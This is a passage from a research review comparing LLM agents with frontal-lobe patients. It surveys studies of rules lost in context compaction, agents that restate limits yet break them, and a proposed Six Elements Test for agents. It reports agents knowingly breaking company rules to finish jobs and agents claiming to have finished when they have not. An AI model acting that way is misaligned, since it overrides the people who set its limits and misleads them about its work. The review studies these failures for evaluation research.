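The last column matters because the question is itself a reminder, so an agent that states the rule correctly may not have retrieved it until the researcher asked. The agent's reasoning before it broke the rule is therefore better evidence of retrieval than its answer afterwards. Most tests of agent memory have the same weakness. According to *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), they consist of questions about the history, whereas users ask for something new, such as a password-reset feature, and expect the agent to apply an old rule without a reminder.

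### Rules lost in compaction

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) shows how an agent can lose a rule altogether. In each test, the agent first got a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. It then did a series of harmless tasks and finally got a request that would break the rule. Seven models never broke it while the full history was in the context window. After the harness compacted the history, they broke it 30% of the time.

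The cause was almost certainly the missing rule. When the summary kept the rule, the agents never broke it, and when the summary dropped it, they broke it 38% of the time. Agents that were never given a rule carried out the forbidden request 47% of the time, so those that lost the rule behaved much as if they had never been told it. In another test, the model GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs after a summary that omitted it, and in none after Chen put the rule back into that summary.

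The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4's, a difference that testing the agent alone would not reveal.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, so 30% is not an estimate for ordinary use. When the limit went from 300 words down to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. A company's own rules, such as a spending limit, were most at risk. Compaction had much less effect when models were asked to do something they tend to refuse anyway, such as disclose a customer's social security number.

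### Rules that are present but fade

Models can also stop following a rule that is still in the context window. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models gradually stop obeying prohibitions but keep obeying instructions to do something. It attributes this to a prohibition from turn 2 having to compete for the model's attention with everything since, while a required phrase appears in each recent reply, where the model can copy it.

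That copying alone could explain much of the difference, and the study could not separate it from weakened attention. A recall probe would help, because if the models went back to obeying the ban after stating it, failed retrieval would be the likely cause.

### Rules that agents state and break

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) used a probe much like this one, but in six-turn chats rather than with agents that use tools. Seven models wrote research proposals under strict limits while the user kept asking for more, for example by telling them to add a component. After each of the first five turns, the model had to restate the limits in a copy of the conversation. The models did this with about 97% accuracy.

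The final proposals still often broke the limits. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs that restated the limits correctly but breached at least one ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42% to 99%. Most of these breaches were mild, and Opus classed 91% of them as stretching a limit. In a smaller sample, human raters found an outright violation in 37% of the proposals written under pressure and 8% of those written in one go.

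The limits were in the context window and the models could repeat them, so forgetting can't explain the breaches. The models may still have failed to retrieve the limits when writing the final proposal, because the copies answered before that point and Kruthof didn't test whether a copy that had just stated the limits would then follow them. The models may also have taken the user's later requests as permission to go beyond the original limits.

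*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that agents break rules they have retrieved, because it examines what the agents wrote before acting. The agents did office jobs that they could not finish without breaking a rule. For instance, a payment might need two signatures and have only one, when everyone else who could sign it was away. The right response was to do what was allowed, stop and report back.

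In some runs, the harness told the agent to finish the job and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped. In those runs, the 12 models broke rules written in a company document 44% of the time on average, ranging from 1% to 90%. In 98% of these violations, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it used any of the work tools. In 87 of 98 sampled violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. It usually gave the user's goal as its reason.

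These agents remembered the rule but put finishing the job ahead of it, so a better memory would not have helped. The failure can also happen in a short episode, since an agent can make the same choice as soon as it reaches the missing signature.

### Putting the rule back

Lost rules are the easiest to fix. In Chen's tests, the harness kept the rules in a protected store and inserted them word for word after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens each time and reduced violations from 30% to zero. The agents completed 99% of the permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history, so the fix didn't make them overcautious.

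This test favoured reinserting the rule, though, because the models never broke a rule that was in their context. Lee and colleagues' agents already had the rule in their context, so reinserting it would probably help them much less.

Where the rule is written can make a bigger difference. Lee and colleagues' agents broke the same rule in 5% of runs when the user put it in the task instructions, and in 32% when it was only in a company document. With the instruction to keep going, the rates rose to 9% and 44%. Users can therefore prevent many violations by copying the important rules into their requests.

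### Reminders and self-checks

General reminders have had mixed results. Kruthof had models review the original brief after the second and fourth turns, which reduced breaches in some models but not others. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total at every turn. This helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner, and they then did worse. The Qwen models that reason before answering hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking the old ones.

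Reminding agents to finish the job can make them break more rules. Instructions to keep going raised violations of document rules from 32% to 44%. Violations barely changed when the harness sent only a neutral notice each time an agent stopped, so the increase seems to have come from the push to finish rather than the interruption. Half of the extra violations came before the harness had sent any follow-up, when the agent had only its initial instructions.

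### Plans outside the model

A harness can also store the agent's plan. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) built an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games. The language model could propose goals and experiments, but ordinary program code turned them into a plan, stored it, and passed it to the part of the agent that chose the moves. The agent's abandonment score was 0 with this plan store and 1.00 without it. A score of 1.00 means that the agent departed from the plan at essentially every step that Arjmandi could score.

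This evidence is much weaker than it looks from the numbers. It comes from one game, with three runs in each condition, and only two of the runs without the plan store could be scored. To score them, the program worked out in the background what the plan would have been, without showing it to the agent. An agent can hardly follow a plan it has never seen, so we would expect a score near 1.00 even from an agent that never abandons its plans. A fairer comparison would show both agents the plan at the start, then keep showing it to only one of them.

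The agent didn't succeed when it followed the plan either. It completed no levels in the project's 52 runs, with or without the plan store.

In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) report a more useful result from a similar idea. Their agent spent ten days reproducing a published machine-learning experiment, while a person checked in once a day. The agent kept its plan, decisions and progress in files, which it read to continue after each of 47 context resets. It reproduced the result, but this was a single project with no comparison, so we don't know how it would have done without the files.

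One episode in the project comes closer to a comparison. After three sessions without guidance, training a large model took 958 seconds per step. The lead agent then wrote a ranked list of six possible causes and sent the worker a new written instruction every 30 minutes. Within one session, the time fell to 180 seconds. The list may have helped more than the regular instructions, or the fourth session may have benefited from the first three.

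Written rules did not always keep agents on task. Nijkamp and colleagues report that one worker agent stopped before the job it was watching had finished, which left a machine idle. A rule against this was added to every worker's instructions, but it happened again. The harness was then changed so that a worker could not end its session while its job was running, and the problem did not come back.

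## How well do the patients serve as a model for the agents?

Some AI researchers already compare language models to frontal patients. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that training on more and more text has given models the equivalent of the back of the brain, with its knowledge and fluent language, but not of the prefrontal cortex. It likens them to people with prefrontal damage who speak fluently but fail at multi-step plans. It concludes that developers must build an executive layer around the model, because more training won't produce one.

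Not everyone with prefrontal damage fails at plans, so a useful comparison with agents has to specify which patients and which failures it covers. A comparison based on strategy application disorder would have to include the patients' good scores on short tests, their knowledge of the rules, their typical mistakes, how much cues help them, how much their performance varies, and the cause of the disorder.

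### Do models pass the structured tests?

*Artificial Neuropsychology* (2023) reports an encouraging early result. A GPT model found near-optimal solutions to the Tower of Hanoi and followed the rules. The study also used a new variant of the puzzle, in case the training data included the usual solutions.

De Langis, Park and colleagues tested open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on digit recall and card sorting in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026). The models could repeat 50 digits, whereas people manage about seven. But they sorted 12% to 52% of the cards correctly, compared with 77% for healthy adults, and the 52% came from a prompt that spelled out a strategy. Patients with strategy application disorder pass the card-sorting test, so these models are a poor match for them.

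Stronger models do much better on card-sorting tests if they reason in writing first. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*. When the models answered straight away, they completed at most 10% of the possible runs of ten correct sorts. When they wrote out their reasoning and got the cards as text, they completed 92% to 100%, compared with 95% for 30 healthy people. They did about as well when the researchers disguised the test as a classification of alien planetary systems, so memory of the original test probably doesn't explain the scores.

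*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found much the same with ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best matched or beat people when the cards were presented as text, but they did worse with pictures. The human group had only 11 people.

An agent version of card sorting is less reassuring. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents 90 scheduling requests and three groups of tools that did the same job, only one of which worked at any time. The working group changed now and then, and the agent could tell only because its calls started to fail. In matched runs, the working group stayed the same. At the last change, GPT-5.5 completed 100% of requests if its tools kept working and 69% if it had to find a group that had never worked before. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures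 were 81% and 23%.

### Forty coloured words

Results on the Stroop test depend on how many words the model sees at once. In *Machine Psychophysics*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 108 models that can read images, showing them one coloured word at a time. Some were nearly perfect, and GPT-4o did well on words printed in a conflicting colour.

Suketu Patel and colleagues then used longer lists. According to *AI fails classic attention test* in PNAS Nexus, GPT-4o named 91% of conflicting colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was steady up to twenty words but fell to 24% at forty. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 gave similar results, whereas people stay accurate on long lists.

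The models failed because the meaning of the words interfered, not because they had trouble perceiving the colours. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, reports excellent accuracy on long lists when the words and colours matched. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the models were also nearly perfect when they named the colours of strings of Xs.

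This result is weak evidence for the analogy. The models passed a short test and failed a longer one, but a long list of colour words is still a structured test, with one instruction and no switch to remember. The models failed because of the list's length rather than the open-endedness that makes the patients fail.

Patel told Dolan that models which run code tend to solve the task perfectly. He regards this as dodging the test, like a person who blurs their vision to avoid reading the words. That objection is fair if we want to know whether a model can suppress a habit, but the score with code is more relevant for predicting how an agent will do at work, where it can normally run code.

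Many open models have trouble even with single words. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 of them on a text version of the Stroop test. When the word and the colour conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 93% to 56%, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. All but three of the models answered without reasoning first, which probably lowered their accuracy. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) also reports interference in most of its models, but it asked them "What color is the word in this image?", which a model could reasonably take to mean the colour that the word names.

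There seem to be no published card-sorting or Stroop results for the strongest current models, GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did well when the cards were presented as text, so their successors very likely would too. But GPT-5 failed on the long Stroop lists, and we can't assume that newer models handle them. So the first part of the analogy holds for the best models on some tests, mostly when they can reason in writing.

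### Knowing the rules and breaking them

The evidence that agents can state a rule and still break it is stronger. In Kruthof's chats, models restated their limits almost perfectly but often exceeded them, and Lee's office agents usually wrote down the rule before they broke it. Both resemble the 1991 patients, who had the rules on a card. Agents that lost a rule in compaction do not, because the patients could look at the card at any time.

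A similar gap exists in social reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that models are better at answering questions about what other people think than at acting on that knowledge, and argues that acting on it matters more for agents.

Even when the patients and the agents behave alike, the reasons may differ. Lee's agents usually explained that they were putting the user's goal first, which looks like a bad decision, but Shallice and Burgess thought their patients' intentions failed to come back to mind. A patient who spends too long on the sums because she has decided they matter more would match these agents better, but she would not be a typical case of the disorder.

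It is easy to read too much into this kind of evidence. In one example from the Stroop study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised a picture of ten words as a Stroop test and listed each word with its colour, but got only seven of the ten right. These errors don't show a failure to follow instructions, because the model was given only the picture and had to infer the task.

### Which mistakes do they make?

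The patients' main mistake was to stay on one task too long. The vending, trading and office studies did not measure how agents divide their effort between unfinished tasks, so there is no evidence from them on whether agents make the same mistake.

The agents' measured behavior resembles the patients' in some cases but not in others. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit after their instructions changed, which resembles a patient who doesn't switch tasks. But the vending agent that declared its business closed gave up far too early, and other agents announce that they have finished when they haven't. Both mistakes are nearly the opposite of the patients'.

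The models' card-sorting errors don't match those of typical frontal patients either, who tend to stick with an old rule. The models that de Langis and colleagues tested stuck with an old rule on at most 10% of cards and made other errors on 39% to 81%. De Langis and colleagues think this is because the models never learned a rule well enough to get stuck on it.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that weaker models sorting picture cards made most of their errors after finding the right rule. The models either stopped following it or went back to one that had already failed. Stuss's patients with damage to the lower inner frontal lobes also dropped correct rules after several right answers. If these models resemble any patients, it may be this group, who failed a structured test.

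People and models can also find different parts of the same task hard. One test Haznitrama and colleagues used was a search for tokens hidden in boxes, where it helps to remember which boxes are empty. People did better when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had that record, and several still did very badly when the boxes were shown as pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with pictures alone and 0.99 with an added text description that contained no new information.

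### Do cues help?

Agents can benefit from instructions, but the patients improved when they heard a tone that carried no information about the task. Ye added a short instruction to the agents' prompt to reuse the tool that had most recently worked and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's score for staying with the working tools rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The two weaker models hardly improved.

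GPT-5.5 improved less than the rise in its score suggests. Its starting score was low largely because it called other tools alongside the right one. Those extra calls lower the score, but the agent often still completes the task. The policy also gave the agent a strategy, which a tone can't do, so the policy's success doesn't show that the agent already had a strategy and wasn't using it.

Notes helped the models less than we might expect from the patients. Haznitrama and colleagues restated the current state of the task and the earlier moves at every turn. This made no significant difference to the search for tokens, and even in the version of card sorting where it helped most, the benefit fell just short of significance. Notes can make up for missing memory, but these models already had access to their history.

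In the agent studies, the closest equivalent to the tones is the neutral notice that Lee's harness sent whenever an agent stopped. The notice barely changed how often agents broke rules. This is weak evidence of a conflict with the Hotel result, because the tones came while patients were busy, whereas the notice came after the agent had stopped, and nobody had told the agents to treat it as a reminder of their overall aims.

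### Variation between runs

A researcher can run the same model on the same task 50 times, each time with no memory of earlier runs. The patients' tests can't be repeated this way, so we know a good deal about how much agents vary from run to run but almost nothing about how much a patient varies from day to day.

Some agents' performance varies a lot from run to run. In Ye's study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to settle on one group of tools early in a run and keep it, so it did very well when it had picked the right group and very badly otherwise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on three identical attempts at an easy version of the token search ranged from poor to good, with a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.38.

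Most accounts of the disorder treat it as a lasting loss, so a patient should fail fairly reliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's vending runs ranged from profit to collapse, so it sometimes failed at a job it could do. The patients who improved with tones might also have failed at tasks they could do. Until someone tests patients repeatedly on new versions of these tasks, we can't tell whether they fail more reliably than the agents.

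### A lesion and a training history

The analogy is weakest on the cause of the failures. AP had organised his life before his accident, and the injury impaired his ability to do so. A model has no earlier, healthy state. If it organises long tasks badly, its training may never have given it the ability, or may have taught it habits that interfere, such as finishing whatever is in front of it. The healthy adults who ignored the plus and minus signs in Duncan's letter task may be a better comparison than the patients, because they had no lesion either.

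This also makes it hard to say what a normal score would be. Researchers compare patients with healthy people of similar age and IQ, but nobody can say which model is the healthy counterpart of GPT-5. One option is to damage a model deliberately and compare it with the intact version, as *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) does, with word recall and a Stroop test among its control tasks. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) argues that if damage to a model component produces the same errors as damage to a particular brain region, the two probably carry out related computations.

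Damaging parts of a model is a good way to find out what they do. It can't explain why an undamaged agent drifts, but a researcher could use it to check whether agents resemble the patients. If damage to some component made an agent neglect half of its jobs but didn't affect its performance on short tests, there would be a mechanism to support the analogy.

Patients and agents also differ in how they can tell the time. A patient at a desk feels the minutes pass, perhaps inaccurately, and can look at the clock. An agent has only text, so unless the harness supplies a clock, ten minutes of waiting can look the same to it as ten seconds, and the number of tokens it has written is a poor guide to how much time has passed. An agent that misses a deadline may therefore have had no way of knowing the time, whereas a patient who fails to lift the cover off a clock could have checked.

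Memory differs even more. Unlike a person, an agent can reread its original instructions word for word after hours of work, as long as they are in its context window, but it can also lose them instantly if the harness deletes them. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory in AI, argues that models need a lasting memory of events to stay coherent on projects that exceed the context window. The lack of such a memory is a plausible cause of failure on very long projects, but it can't be the only one, because the agents in Ye's study had their full history throughout and still kept calling tools that no longer worked.

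Studies of fluid intelligence ask whether the patients' failures reflect a specific problem or just lower general ability, and the same question applies to the agents. Haznitrama and colleagues found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation between 156 models on ten standard benchmarks, so general ability matters a lot on such tests. *World Agent* (2026), which tests whether models can keep a simulated world running, reports that this skill doesn't simply rise with a model's general quality, and that putting the same model in a different harness doesn't close the gap. That resembles the Hotel result, but the evidence comes from only nine models, most of which had very similar scores.

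### What the comparison is good for

Even if models have nothing like a frontal lobe, we can learn from the patients that a good score on structured tests is poor evidence about open-ended work. In research on the patients, psychologists varied who decides when to switch, whether a cue is present, the content of the cue and how soon the person gets feedback. Developers could vary these conditions one at a time when they test agents, instead of only making the tasks longer.

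Short tests often leave out the relevant ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists setting and maintaining goals as an executive function separate from planning, inhibition and flexibility. In card sorting and the Stroop test, the examiner sets the goal, so these tests don't show whether patients can set their own.

Direct evidence supports the objection that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar mechanism. In a memory task where people say whether a letter matches the one two places back, both people and models are more easily fooled by near-matches than by other non-matching letters. But Hou and colleagues found that the models wrongly accepted 33% of those other letters, against 7% for people. A researcher who looked only at the difference in error rates between the two kinds of letter would have concluded that models and people were alike.

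A model can imitate a patient on request. When Hao and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play someone with poor inhibitory control, it completed an average of 1.5 runs of correct card sorts, down from all five. They matched its errors to those of patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes, but warned that the model might be acting out a stereotype. Only the prompt had changed, so a model can score like a patient for reasons that don't apply to patients.

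I think the objection rules out using the patients to explain agents, but not giving agents the patients' tests. We can only find out whether an aid that helps patients also helps agents by trying it on agents, and the same goes for the executive layer that *Beyond Scaling* recommends.

### Proposal: a Six Elements Test for agents

Nobody seems to have given a language model the Six Elements or Multiple Errands test. An agent version would take fairly little work to build and would supply the missing evidence about how agents divide their effort.

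The agent would get six queues of office work, two each of three kinds: classifying customer emails, checking invoices and correcting references. Each queue would hold 100 items. The agent would have 120 minutes on a simulated clock, and each item would take 30 to 90 seconds, so it could finish only about 120 of the 600. It would have to do some items from every queue and could not switch directly between two queues of the same kind. Early items in each queue would earn more points. As in the Hotel test, the main score would be the total deviation from an equal share of time, here 20 minutes per queue. An even split would score 0, and spending all the time on one queue would score 200. The researcher would count rule breaks and untouched queues separately.

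The agent should see the time only when it requests it, and the time per item should vary, because otherwise it could count items instead. It should answer the items itself, since writing a program to work through all six queues would make the test trivial, much as code does for the Stroop test. The items should be ones that the model gets right at least 99% of the time in a fresh context window, so that difficulty can't explain a bad score. The wording should be new, since current models' training data probably includes descriptions of the Six Elements Test. In the main version, the harness should not compact the history.

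The researcher would then change one thing at a time:

- In the commanded version, the harness tells the agent when to switch and to which queue. The items and the length stay the same.
- In the short version, the agent has 12 simulated minutes, or two per queue. It still has to switch at least five times without being told.
- In the alert version, a neutral message appears at random moments, never at the ideal time to switch. Half of the agents learn beforehand that it may remind them to think about their overall aim, and the other half learn to ignore it.
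- For the recall probe, the researcher saves the run when the agent has spent 30 minutes on one queue. Ten copies have to state the rules and then carry on, and ten carry on without the question. The second ten are necessary because some copies would switch anyway.

The explanations make different predictions about these versions:

| If the main problem is | Long run, commanded switches | Short run, agent decides | Alerts with the hint | After the recall question |
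|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant chance of error at each step | Same error rate per step | Same error rate per step, so fewer errors in total | No effect | No effect |
| A build-up of text or earlier mistakes | Gets worse late in the run | Does well | Little effect | Little effect |
| An intention that doesn't come back | Does well | Stays too long on some queues | Switches sooner | States the rule and switches |
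| A preference for finishing the current queue | Does well if it obeys commands | Stays too long on some queues | Little effect | States the rule and stays |

An agent that fits the third row would be the closest match to the patients. For an agent that fits the second row, the long Stroop lists would be a better guide to its failures than any of the research on patients. Testing for a lost rule needs a separate version of the test, in which the harness compacts the history halfway through and either keeps the rules in the summary or drops them. If agents do badly only when the summary omits the rules, reminding them to think about their aims would not solve the problem.

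Healthy people should take the same test with the same simulated clock. They divide their time unevenly on the Hotel test, so an agent that does so here may be no worse than they are. Ideally, some patients with strategy application disorder would take it too. If they passed, the new test would lack whatever made the original hard for them, and a good score from an agent would mean little.

Because agents vary so much from run to run, a handful of runs isn't enough. If agents neglect a queue in 40% of runs in one version of the task and 10% in another, about 40 runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The strongest models may well write out a schedule before they start and follow it to the end. In that case, the researcher could add unexpected jobs partway through, as happens in a real office, and see whether the agent goes back to the queues it had left.
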